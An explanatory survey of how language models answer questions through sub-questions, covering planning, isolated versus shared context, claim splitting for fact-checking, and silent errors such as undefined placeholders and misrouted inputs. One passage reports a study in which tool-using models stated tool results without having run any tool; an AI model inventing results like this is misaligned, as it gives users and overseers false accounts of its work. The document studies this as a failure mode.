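# How language models go wrong when they answer a question through sub-questions and combine the answers

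## How a question is split, answered in parts and put back together

In question decomposition, a program has a large language model break a question into sub-questions, answer each one in a separate call, and combine these sub-answers into a final answer. A call is one run of the model on one piece of text, the prompt. In each call, the model can draw only on the prompt and what it learned in training. The decomposition, or plan, consists of the sub-questions, their order and the links between them. In direct answering, the usual alternative, the model receives the original question whole.

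Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, print a small example. The question is "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?", and the plan has three steps:

1. "Which countries were the founding members of the European Union?" The reply is a list, which the program stores as {answer_1}.
2. "What is the capital city of {answer_1}?" The reply is another list, {answer_2}.
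3. "Which is the northernmost city in capital among {answer_2}?" The reply is one name, {answer_3}.

The names in braces are placeholders. Before it runs a step, the program replaces each placeholder with the sub-answer it stands for. Step 2 therefore has to wait for step 1, and this link is called a dependency. Even this simple-looking example has three possible answers, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark, depending on how one reads two of its words.

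### Origins

Ought, a research non-profit, first tried the idea with people, before the language models that now carry it out existed. In a 2018 talk, Ought described workspaces that each hold one question. The person in a workspace can reply, take notes or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to somebody else, who has perhaps fifteen minutes and sees nothing of the wider problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving hard problems from "small and mostly context-free contributions". In the talk, Ought also acknowledged that some problems might not suit this method. For example, a reader halfway through a mathematics textbook relies on concepts built up over weeks, which someone new to the subject can't learn in fifteen minutes.

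Researchers in language processing took up decomposition for a different purpose, to represent what a question means. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, had crowd workers decompose 83,978 questions from ten existing datasets. Each step in their format performs one of thirteen operations, such as selecting, filtering, counting or comparing. A step can refer to the result of an earlier step by number (#1, #2), and the last step returns the answer. Because steps refer only to earlier ones, they form a graph without loops. Hasson and Berant (2021), in *Question Decomposition with Dependency Graphs*, used this graph structure to train a parser that predicts all the links between steps at once. Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *MoNaCo*, applied the format to 1,315 questions that take people a long time to answer. Their plans average about five steps, but some steps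 are repeated for every item in a list, so the average question requires 66 separate sub-questions.

Prompting methods followed once models could write the sub-questions themselves. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2023) introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model lists the easier sub-problems and then solves them in order. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) sends each kind of sub-question to its own prompt or to a tool such as a search engine. In *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a planner writes the whole plan before any evidence is gathered, with placeholders (#E1, #E2) where the evidence will go.

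### Why split a question at all

Ought wanted steps that a person can check. Its later primer on factored cognition contrasts systems whose reasoning steps people supervise with systems that people judge only by their final results. Someone who can't tell at a glance whether "Germany" is right can still check six countries and six capitals. This helps only if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. They may not be with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning in a single call. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into the written reasoning and measured how often the final answer changed. It changed 9.6% of the time with chain of thought, and 33.6% of the time when the model had answered sub-questions in separate calls.

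A question may also be split because the text it depends on is too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can read in one call. Ought faced this problem with people answering sub-questions, since nobody can paste a novel into a sub-question about why its protagonist crashed the car. Ought used pointers, which are references that the next person can open when needed. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) does something similar for models. The long text stays outside the prompt, and the model writes code to inspect it and calls itself on snippets. This let the model handle inputs more than ten times the length of its context window.

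*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model that can call itself can solve any problem needing up to exp(O(S(n))) steps of computation, where S(n) is the amount of text each call has room for on a problem of size n. A standard model working in one unbroken context would need a context of that exponential length. The proof does not show whether a trained model would write the right sub-calls.

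The third motive is accuracy, and the gains in early experiments were large. Zhou and colleagues asked a GPT-3 model to join the last letters of a list of words. With four words, chain of thought got 84.2% right and least-to-most prompting got 94.0%. With twelve words, chain of thought got 31.8% and least-to-most prompting got 74.0%. Newer models can also gain a lot. Madhwal and colleagues saw Llama 3.3 70B rise from 45.5% to 72.4% on one set of questions, though the frontier models they tested gained little or nothing.

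### The stages

Radhakrishnan and colleagues name three stages: decomposition, answering the sub-questions, and recomposition. Two more stages, filling in earlier answers and screening material for relevance, usually go unnamed because a few lines of code or a side prompt handle them.

**Writing the sub-questions.** The model normally works from instructions and a small set of solved examples; Radhakrishnan and colleagues used fourteen. The instructions can restrict how much each sub-question covers. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), the main model has to limit each request to roughly one entity and one fact about it, so a comparison of several entities becomes one request per entity. Madhwal and colleagues had a strong model write or translate the decompositions, then checked every one by hand to rule out bad ones.

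**Filling in earlier answers.** In most systems, a program replaces placeholders in later sub-questions with the text of earlier answers. When an earlier answer is a list, as in the example, the second step can be one call that names all six countries or six calls that name one each. Khot and colleagues have a "foreach" operator for making separate calls, and the software behind *MoNaCo* also writes one follow-up question per item. Radhakrishnan and colleagues have the model fill in the answers itself, by rewriting its list of open sub-questions after each round and replacing the references with values.

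**Answering.** A sub-question doesn't have to go to a language model. In *MoNaCo*, people answered the factual steps and short Python programs did the counting, grouping and comparing. When a model does answer, its instructions affect whether gaps in its knowledge are visible. The sub-question prompt used by Madhwal and colleagues instructs the model to reply in one to three words where natural and to give its best single answer when unsure, so the model returns an answer even when it doesn't know the answer.

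**Screening for relevance.** This stage is found mainly in systems that search documents. The model reads each passage or sub-answer and judges whether it is relevant to the question. *TRACE* (2026), a system for searching digital archives, also lets the model hold a doubtful passage. When the search ends, the model reviews all the held passages in light of everything it has accepted. Madhwal and colleagues tested models without any documents, so their procedure has no screening stage and every sub-answer goes on to the next step.

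**Aggregation.** In the *Break* format, the output of the last step is the answer. Other systems call the model once more to produce it. In *ReWOO*, that call receives the original question, the plan and the evidence. Xu and colleagues report better results when the prompt says to use the plan and evidence "with caution", which they attribute to the model's ability to compensate for some earlier failures. Madhwal and colleagues instead tell the model to use only the chain of sub-questions and sub-answers. When the chain is wrong, a model told to be cautious may still answer correctly from its own knowledge, but a person checking the steps will then find that they do not lead to that answer.

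### Fixed and revised plans

*ReWOO* is the clearest case of a plan fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues compared it with ReAct, in which the model thinks, calls a tool and reads the result before deciding what to do next. ReAct resends the whole history to the model at every step, so the amount of text grows with the square of the number of steps. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need more than one fact, ReAct used about 9,800 tokens (word fragments) per question and was 40.8% accurate, while *ReWOO* used about 2,000 and was 42.4% accurate. Planning before seeing any tool results did not lower accuracy in this test, though the problems were short and the model was GPT-3.5.

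A fixed plan can't be changed in response to what its steps return. Suppose the first step of the example returns the six countries with a note that Germany had a different capital at the time. The plan still continues to its next line as written. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for revision on the general ground that evidence sometimes contradicts the plan that led to it.

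Systems differ in how much they revise the plan of sub-questions. Khot and colleagues' system has no full plan, and the model writes each sub-question after seeing the answers so far. Under the revision prompt in *D²Plan* (2026), the model replaces all the remaining sub-questions with one to five new ones. *REAP* (2025) revises less, keeping the complete plan and updating it by rule while answers arrive as expected. If a step has several valid answers, the program copies the steps that depend on it into parallel branches. The model rewrites a step only when it has not learned enough to proceed. *TRACE* reconsiders the remaining sub-questions before each new one and caps their number to limit computation.

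Ahmadnia and Caragea (2026), in *ReHoPER*, measured how much it helps to revise the list of sub-questions after each answer. Their model drafts a short list, answers the first new sub-question, discards the rest and drafts again. After each answer it also attempts the original question, and a majority vote over all these attempts gives the final answer. Across seven open-weight models and three benchmarks, this method averaged 62.7%, 64.4% and 66.7% with three prompt styles. When the model instead kept its first list and followed it to the end, the averages were 59.0%, 61.3% and 62.9%.

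The cause of the three- to four-point gain is not entirely clear. The fixed version stops when its list runs out, so it may vote over fewer attempts. The gap was also widest, at 6.6 to 9.5 points, on a letter-joining task whose steps are known from the start, where nothing the model learns along the way should change the plan. Some of the gain probably comes from asking more questions, or asking them again, rather than from adapting to earlier answers. Individual models sometimes did better with the fixed list. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 76.8% with it and 75.3% without it under one prompt style.

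### Isolated and shared context

A separate design choice is how much context each call receives. In an isolated context, the model receives only its own sub-question and the values passed to it, not the original question or the other steps. In a shared context, everything is in one running text. Madhwal and colleagues test both arrangements on the same plans, calling the isolated one "Incremental" and the shared one "Assistive".

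Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2023 that answering sub-questions in isolated contexts made a model of the Claude 1.3 generation less accurate but also harder to mislead. Over 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 85.6% of final answers were correct when the sub-questions shared one context, and 81.8% when they were isolated. But when the researchers added a misleading cue to the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, accuracy fell by 16.0 points with the shared context and by only 3.6 with isolated ones. Leaving the cue out of a call's context prevents it from affecting that call's answer, though a helpful hint that is left out can't be used either.

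In the running example, the second call's answer depends on a single word in the first call's reply. If the first call replies "Germany", the isolated second call will most likely return Berlin. If it replies "West Germany", a valid name for the country that joined in the 1950s, the second call will return Bonn. The second call's prompt contains nothing else to indicate which capital the question needs.

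Many systems fall somewhere in between. Zhou and colleagues include all earlier sub-questions and answers in each new prompt and put the original question last. In *Think Big, Search Small*, the main model keeps the original question and makes the final comparison, while the search model receives only narrow requests. *TRACE* passes only a written briefing of confirmed facts and remaining gaps from one sub-question to the next. *MoNaCo* also gave its human workers context, showing them the original question next to each sub-question to clear up ambiguities.

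### The example worked by hand

The European Union in the strict sense dates from November 1993, when the Maastricht Treaty took effect in twelve states. The communities it grew out of began in the 1950s with six members: Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. "Founding members" usually means these six.

With today's capitals, the second step gives Berlin (52.52° north), Amsterdam (52.37°), Brussels (50.85°), Luxembourg (49.61°), Paris (48.86°) and Rome (41.90°). Berlin is the northernmost by 0.15 degrees, or about 17 kilometres, so the answer is Germany. But in the 1950s West Germany's provisional capital was Bonn, at 50.73°. With Bonn in place of Berlin, Amsterdam is the northernmost and the answer is the Netherlands.

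Using the twelve member states of 1993 adds the capitals Copenhagen (55.68°), Dublin (53.35°), London (51.51°), Madrid (40.42°), Lisbon (38.72°) and Athens (37.98°). Copenhagen is the farthest north, so the answer is now Denmark, whether Germany's capital is taken to be Bonn or Berlin.

The usual sense of "founding member" and the present tense of "has" both favour the first reading. On that reading, the correct sequence of answers is the six states, their six present capitals, Berlin, and finally Germany. "The Netherlands" and "Denmark" are defensible under other readings, but a scorer with a single gold answer (the one accepted as correct) would mark them wrong.

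The question asks for a member state, but the third step of the printed plan returns a city. Madhwal and colleagues require that correct sub-answers lead to the same final answer as the original question, and taken literally this plan stops one step short. Their isolated procedure includes an aggregation call that is given the original question and can turn Berlin into Germany. However, that call may use only the chain, and if the second step was run as a single call, the chain holds a list of countries and a list of capitals that can be matched only by their order.

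The *Break* format avoids this difficulty. Its superlative operator takes a set of things and a number for each, and returns the thing with the highest number. The plan would be to list the founding members, find the capital of each, find the latitude of each capital, and return the member whose capital has the highest latitude. Each latitude stays paired with its member until the last step, so the final answer is a state.

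### Where an error can enter

Each stage can go wrong while the others work. An undefined reference, which is a placeholder with no value, may stop the program, but most other faults are silent errors that produce well-formed, plausible output with no warning.

| Stage | Error that can enter | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the sub-questions | The decomposition omits a step or asks for the wrong thing | The plan ends on a city |
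| Filling in earlier answers | Undefined reference, or misrouted input (a real value in the wrong place) | Step 3 receives the countries instead of the capitals |
| Answering | Wrong sub-answer, sometimes because an isolated context lacks a needed detail | "West Germany" leads to Bonn |
| Screening for relevance | Wrong relevance verdict, or a right one that later steps ignore | The model rejects a passage on Berlin |
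| Aggregation | Wrong final answer from correct sub-answers | The last call pairs Berlin with the wrong country |

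## Sub-questions that ask the wrong thing or cannot be answered alone

A correct answer to a sub-question can still be useless if the sub-question was the wrong one to ask. Four faults can cause this. A sub-question may change the meaning of the original question, or lack context that the answering model needs. The plan may also leave out a step, or include steps that the question does not need. The table shows each fault in the running example, where the expected answer is Germany. Every reply in the table is a fair answer to the sub-question as written.

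| Fault | Sub-question | Reply | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | Step 1 becomes "Which countries are members of the European Union?" | The 27 present members | Finland (Helsinki, 60.17° north) |
| Missing context | Step 1 becomes "Which countries were the founding members?" | The twelve founders of NATO | Iceland (Reykjavik, 64.15° north) |
| Missing step | The plan skips the capitals and asks "Which of {answer_1} is the northernmost?" | Germany | Germany, by luck |
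| Surplus step | The plan adds "What was West Germany's capital in the 1950s?" | Bonn | The Netherlands, if the last call uses Bonn instead of Berlin |

The missing-context fault occurs when a model sees a sub-question without the original question. A model that receives only "Which countries were the founding members?" has to guess the organisation, and NATO is a reasonable guess. Including the original question would remove the need to guess. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noted that some of their sub-questions could not be answered in isolation. Including the original question is less likely to help when the sub-question has changed the meaning. "Which countries are members of the European Union?" is already clear, so a model that also sees the original will probably still list all 27.

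The plan with the missing step reaches the right answer because Germany extends farther north than the other five founders and also has the northernmost capital. If we count the twelve member states of 1993 as the founders, the same plan gives the United Kingdom, because the Shetland Islands lie north of Denmark. The correct answer is then Denmark, which has the northernmost capital of the twelve.

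### Planning compared with searching

*Think Big, Search Small* measured how much the final answer depends on the model that writes the sub-questions and how much on the model that answers them. In its system, a planner writes sub-questions and a searcher answers each one from Wikipedia in an isolated context. A third model, which is the same in every test, writes the final answer from the original question, the sub-questions and the searcher's reports. The experimenters used 3,869 questions from five datasets, most of which need more than one fact. They first varied the planner while keeping the smallest searcher, then varied the searcher while keeping the strongest planner. Scores are the percentage of final answers that exactly match the reference answer. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

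| Model in the varied role | Planner varied, searcher Qwen3-1.7B | Searcher varied, planner DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.86 | 39.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.04 | 40.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.59 | 41.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.26 | 40.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.94 | 40.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.18 | 41.77 |

A better planner added 11.3 points and a better searcher added 2.6, so planning limits accuracy far more than searching does in this system. The difference is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the searcher varied only under the strongest planner. Other runs in the study, which used one model in both roles, provide some evidence about weaker planners. Replacing the 1.7B searcher with a 14B one raised the score by 4.3 points under a Qwen3-14B planner, compared with 1.5 points under DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The pattern is uneven, though, since the 4B searcher did slightly worse than the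 1.7B one under a 4B planner.

Besides wording sub-questions, the planner reads the reports, chooses what to ask next and decides when to stop. It may also know some of the facts already. A DeepSeek model from the same family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36.65% of the test questions without search, compared with 18.58% for Qwen3-32B. A planner that already knows the person or place linking two facts can more easily ask the right next question. The 11.3 points therefore measure planning in a broad sense, including knowledge.

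The searcher's own weakness was narrow, in that it rarely searched twice. The untrained 1.7B model made a second search in only 11 of 6,348 calls, while a stronger model did so in 40% of its calls. After training on selected examples of good searches, the 1.7B searcher scored 41.81, level with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same role.

One failure in the study shows how a correct searcher can return a useless answer. The question asks for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as planner, the steps were:

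1. "Who was the father of Hugh Montgomerie?" The searcher found Alexander Montgomerie.
2. "Who was the mother of Alexander Montgomerie?" The searcher found Margaret Montgomerie, the gold answer.

With Qwen3-1.7B as planner and the same searcher, they were:

1. The planner asked for Hugh's mother. The searcher correctly found Anne Livingstone.
2. The planner asked for Anne Livingstone's parents. The system then gave Helenor Hay as its final answer, which is the wrong grandmother.

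Both of the searcher's replies in the second run were accurate, so a larger searcher would have found the same people. The planner could also revise its plan between steps, and its input included Anne Livingstone's name when it wrote the second question, but it continued along the wrong side of the family.

A sub-question can also change the original question's meaning in smaller ways. The planner's prompt in *Think Big, Search Small* works through a question about which agreement the country containing the island of Niulakita committed to. Once the searcher has identified the country as Tuvalu, the next question should be "What agreement did Tuvalu commit to?" The prompt rules out "What treaties has Tuvalu ratified?" because ratifying a treaty is a different relation from committing to an agreement. It also rules out a question about Tuvalu's international agreements in general, which would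 return a list. Another rule forbids guesses, such as telling the searcher that a creek is "likely in Arkansas" when it is in South Dakota.

The prompt requires the planner to keep the exact names and relations of the original question. This guards against drift, but some sub-questions need words that the original question does not contain. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, trained a model to write sub-questions that suit the models answering them. One of their examples is a question about how many years the services sector took to rebound, with a passage that describes a fall in 2002 and a rebound in 2003. The system generated one sub-question about when the sector rebounded and another about when it started "to take a dip", and a calculator subtracted one year from the other. The original question never mentions a dip, so a planner confined to its wording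 could not easily write a sub-question about the starting year.

### Making a sub-question self-contained

Even capable models can go wrong when a sub-question is vague. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an Anthropic engineering post from June 2025, describes a lead model that divides a research task among sub-agents, models that search on their own and report back. At first the lead model could give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead model give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The post offers this as an example and does not measure how often it happened.

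A sub-question is self-contained if someone who sees nothing else would understand it as intended. The writer has to replace pronouns with names, tell apart people or places that share a name, and keep any date or condition that affects the answer. In the running example, if the first step had returned "West Germany", asking "What is the capital of {answer_1} today?" would make Bonn a less likely reply.

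Most measurements of missing context come from claim checking, in which a program splits a text into short claims and judges each one separately against evidence. A claim taken out of its text loses context much as a sub-question does in an isolated call. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence that says John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, supports government regulations. A program might extract only "John Smith supports government regulations", find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and wrongly mark the claim false. The short claim looks complete, so a reader would not notice the missing context.

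For this reason, Metropolitansky and Larson test whether adding context to a claim changes its verdict. They write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for both versions, and compare the two verdicts. Across four extraction methods and two search engines, the verdict differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, although all four methods already tried to make claims self-contained. Some verdicts may have differed because the separate searches returned different pages. The test also avoids flagging claims that leave out context they do not need. For example, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount does not name the court, but only one court can be meant.

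Adding too much context makes a claim harder to check. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) recommend that a claim include enough detail to identify its subject and as little else as possible. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" may be necessary, but if the claim also includes her date of birth and club, many articles that support the main point will not mention them.

Their method uses two prompts. The first has the model identify the subject of the claim, consider whether it knows of others with the same name, and choose a kind of detail that separates them, such as profession or birth year. The second has the model add that detail. They tested this method and two simpler ones on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else:

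| Version of the claim | Correct judgements | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| No added context | 68.7% | 7.6 |
| Light rewriting | 73.4% | 9.9 |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 74.7% | 15.0 |
| Simple instruction to add context | 76.2% | 15.6 |

The simple instruction was the most accurate here, but it often added too much context. In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that 9.6% of claims rewritten with the simple instruction failed only because of an unnecessary detail, compared with 1.7% for light rewriting. In a hand check of 25 claims, their own method got the amount of context right for 52%, compared with 24% for light rewriting and 16% for the simple instruction.

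The first prompt relies on what the model happens to know. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this can introduce errors, and that the method makes the model resolve an ambiguity even when the text does not allow it. Their system drops a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on its meaning, and puts any inferred context in brackets so readers can see what the model added. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) leaves the short pieces unchanged and checks the evidence found for them against the full claim. The equivalent for question answering would be to compare each sub-answer with the original question before using it.

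### Errors in splitting claims

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases that a program judged correctly when it checked a text whole and incorrectly when it split the text first. They found four types of error:

- **Omission of context:** the split leaves out a main claim, a key detail, or a logical relation such as cause or contrast.
- **Ambiguity:** a piece contains an unclear pronoun, a partial name or a vague reference.
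- **Over-decomposition:** the pieces repeat each other or spell out trivial facts.
- **Altered meaning:** a piece adds or contradicts something in the original.

These splitting faults correspond closely to the faults of sub-questions, except that omission covers both missing steps and some missing context. In one example, a text says that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, will depend on several factors. One splitting method produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which is unclear by itself. Another method left the sentence out.

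The effect of splitting a claim depends on the model that checks the pieces. Hu and colleagues tested three splitting methods on claims from *WiCE* (2023), a dataset drawn from Wikipedia. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. The checking model from *MiniCheck* (2024) scored 80.0% on whole claims and between 71.1% and 76.8% on split ones. It did worst with the finest splits, which averaged 3.9 pieces per claim. AlignScore, a weaker checking model, scored 54.8% on whole claims and did best with the finest splits, at 56.9%.

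Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple inequality. Splitting helps when

A(k_d) × (1 − E) > A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

Here A(k_o) is the checker's accuracy on the original text, A(k_d) is its accuracy on the simpler pieces, e_r is the chance that one search for evidence goes wrong, and E is the combined error from splitting and from all the extra searches. Suppose a weak checker is right on 95% of simpler pieces and 85% of original texts, and e_r is 5%. Splitting then helps if E is below 15%. For a strong checker that is right on 93% of original texts, the limit falls to 7%. These figures are illustrative, since Hu and colleagues did not measure E directly.

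For one-sentence texts, the F1 score, which reflects both missed and wrongly flagged cases, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Splitting a long text makes it easier to check up to a point, but beyond that the extra pieces mostly add chances for error.

Hu and colleagues had a model look for the four types of error in each split and then revise it. On one set of chatbot answers, the method that split answers most finely had lowered balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%, and revision raised it to 67.0%. On a set of political claims, the same procedure raised it by only half a point.

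Unnecessary sub-questions can also lead the model off topic. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes/no questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions were about side issues and the model's reasoning followed them. Unnecessary splitting adds expense even when it does no harm. In *MiniCheck*, splitting made checking two to four times as expensive and hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy.

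Splitting too little also causes errors. In a hand check of 30 splits in *WiCE*, five (16.7%) had lost a clause and four (13.3%) were too fine. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that left claims with several parts whole, then accepted them on evidence for only some of the parts. The equivalent error in question answering is to request two facts in a single sub-question and get a reply about only one.

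Even a well-written sub-claim needs evidence that fits it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 399 rumours from Twitter, where checking each rumour whole gave an F1 score of 0.564. The score rose to 0.627 when the model also received the rumour's sub-claims, each with its own human-selected evidence and a gold label of true, false or unverified. It was 0.587 when the sub-claims kept their gold labels but each came with the same full set of evidence. Matched evidence without the labels gave only 0.549, so much of the gain came from telling the model which sub-claims were true. On a second dataset, splitting without labels or matched evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

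### Whether "wrong sub-question" has a fixed meaning

It can be hard to say that a sub-question is wrong in itself, because many different plans can answer the same question. Anthropic reports that its agents may take entirely different valid paths to a goal, which makes it hard to check them against steps set in advance. Splitting a text into claims also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California implemented a plastic bag ban" could be split further, down to "California exists". Gunjal and Durrett cite an earlier comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) shows that such differences can change the factual accuracy score of the same text.

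Whether a sub-question is wrong can depend on the questions that follow it. Even the small planner's question about Hugh Montgomerie's mother, Anne Livingstone, could have belonged to a valid, if longer than necessary, plan. The next two questions could have been whom Anne married, which leads to Hugh's father, and who the father's mother was. The plan failed because its second question was who Anne's parents were.

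One response is to judge sub-questions by their results. *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (2023), a study of questions about images, counts a decomposition as good if it leads the model to the true answer. This is easy to measure, but the plan that skips the capitals and reaches Germany by luck would count as good, while a sound plan would count as bad whenever the model gets one of the facts wrong.

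A better test is whether the plan would produce the right final answer if every sub-question received a correct reply, given what the answering model can see. Madhwal and colleagues used a rule close to this for their own plans. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) applies a similar rule to database queries, where a split is valid if judging the parts makes it possible to judge the whole. Many splits can pass, so the method then looks for the one that gives the most reliable judgement.

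A plan should also pass the test if the facts were different, since it may pass on the actual facts by luck. If Germany moved its capital to Munich, at 48.14° north, the right answer to the running example would become the Netherlands. The plan that skips the capitals fails because it would still return Germany. The plans with changed meaning and missing context already fail on the actual facts. A plan with a surplus step can pass if the last call ignores that step, so the step is better treated as wasteful and risky than as an outright error. There is no single correct plan, as the objection says, but a plan can still be definitely wrong.

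Annotators can agree on most sub-questions without agreeing on which ones are bad. In *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), a study of questions put to databases, two annotators gave the same label to 248 of 258 sub-questions (96%), and the final labels marked 250 as valid. But two people who each marked 97% of the items valid at random would agree about 94% of the time, so 96% agreement is weak evidence that the annotators would pick out the same bad ones. The study also warns that a set of valid sub-questions may still be incomplete or in the wrong order, which judging them one at a time would miss.

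## References to undefined values and inputs sent to the wrong step

Sound sub-questions are of little use if their answers do not reach the steps that need them. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, write the input to a step as

a_j = φ_j(x, o_1, …, o_m)

Here a_j is the input to step j, x is the original question, o_1 to o_m are the outputs of the steps it depends on, and φ_j is the rule that combines them.

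An undefined reference occurs when one of these outputs does not exist when step j runs, so its placeholder has no value. A misrouted input occurs when the output exists but reaches the wrong step or slot. Both errors differ from a false value that reaches the right place. If the capitals step in the running example returns Bonn for Germany and the next step receives Bonn, the value was passed correctly but the answer is wrong. Replacing each sub-answer with its gold value would correct that error but would not repair a missing or wrong link.

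### The variants in the running example

The four-step version of the plan has enough links between steps to show each variant. Its steps return the founding members ({answer_1}), their capitals ({answer_2}), the latitudes of those capitals ({answer_3}) and the final answer ({answer_4}), which should be Germany.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a later step | Step 2 asks for the capital of {answer_4}, which has no value until the plan ends | The model guesses a country and names its capital |
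| Reference to a deleted step | A revision removes step 2, but step 3 still asks for the latitude of {answer_2} | The model guesses a place |
| Unfilled placeholder | Step 2 contains {answer1} without the underscore, so the program finds nothing to replace | The model receives the braces |
| Dependency left out | Step 4 asks "Which country has the northernmost capital?" and includes neither list | Iceland |
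| Two inputs swapped | The latitudes of Berlin and Amsterdam change places | The Netherlands |
| Outdated value | A second run of step 2 corrects Bonn to Berlin, but step 3 still uses the first list | The Netherlands |
| List where one item is expected | Step 2, written for one country, receives all six and returns only "Brussels" | Belgium |

A missing dependency can cause either failure. If step 3 mentions {answer_2} but the plan doesn't tell the program to wait for step 2, a program that runs steps in parallel may start step 3 before {answer_2} has a value. In the table's example, the lists exist, but step 4 never receives them. A program could not catch this error by looking for empty placeholders, because step 4 has no placeholder to check and looks like a complete question about the whole world.

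The final answer does not reliably show which fault occurred. The answer "The Netherlands" can result from swapped latitudes, an outdated list, or a wrong capital for Germany. The answer can also be correct despite a misrouted input. If step 4 receives the names of the capitals instead of their latitudes, a model with enough geographical knowledge may still answer "Germany".

### Why these errors are often silent

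A Python program that uses an undefined name stops and reports the name. A language model accepts any text, including a question with an unfilled placeholder, such as "What is the capital of {answer_4}?" The model may reply that the country is missing, or it may guess "Paris". If it guesses, the next step looks up the latitude of Paris and returns 48.86, and every value from then on has the right form. A prompt that asks for an answer even when the model is unsure, like the one Madhwal and colleagues used, can make guessing more likely.

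The effect of an undefined value also depends on the code that fills in the placeholders. Python's standard formatting method stops with an error if a name has no value. A simple find-and-replace raises no error and leaves the braces in the text. The template library Jinja, by default, also raises no error but inserts nothing, so the model receives "What is the capital of ?".

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found a related way for missing values to go unnoticed. Thirteen models answered requests using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. They reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model. Much of this happened because the surrounding program let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, then accepted the answer without running the call. The answer therefore relied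 on a result that did not exist.

Misrouted inputs tend to be silent for a different reason. The value is real and usually has the right form. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) looks at one way this can happen, when software between the model and a tool changes a call before it arrives. It counts a change as silent if the result sent back to the model contains no error flag and no message about parsing or quoting. Later calls use that result, so a chain can end in a wrong answer even if every later call arrives exactly as the model wrote it.

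Gurram also measured how much harm one wrong input does. After the model had written its first tool call, a program replaced one argument with a wrong value of the right form, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off. The model could detect the change only from the result. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the replacement, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs in which the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose by 44.7 points. This subset was chosen after the fact, so the larger rise is weaker evidence of cause, but it is consistent with the idea that errors do more harm when they produce no error message.

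The error rate without any replacement was high partly because the prompt did not give models the names of the tools' parameters. Both runs in each pair had this problem, so comparing them is still informative. A panel of three language models judged the answers from the same pairs and put the rise at only 2.5 points. The judges compared each answer with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and could not tell whether the reported weather was right.

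### How LLMCompiler fills in values

LLMCompiler is a system that plans several tool calls at once and runs independent ones in parallel. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, illustrate it with a question about how much Microsoft's market value would have to increase to exceed Apple's. It works as follows:

1. A planner model reads the question, descriptions of the tools and a set of rules, then writes a numbered list of tasks. Here, task 1 searches for Microsoft's market value, task 2 searches for Apple's, and task 3 divides one by the other. Task 3 refers to the two results as $1 and $2.
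2. A program called the task fetching unit sends tasks 1 and 2 to run at the same time, because neither depends on the other. It holds back task 3.
3. When both searches are finished, the task fetching unit replaces $1 and $2 in task 3 with the two market values. This needs no language model.
4. After the last task, a model uses the collected results to write the final answer or asks the planner for a new plan.

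The planner's prompt contains rules meant to prevent several faults. Every task must have its own number, and the numbers must increase. Each input must be either a constant or the output of an earlier task, written as a dollar sign followed by that task's number. The planner must also follow each tool's input and output types. A model can still break these rules because they are only instructions in a prompt.

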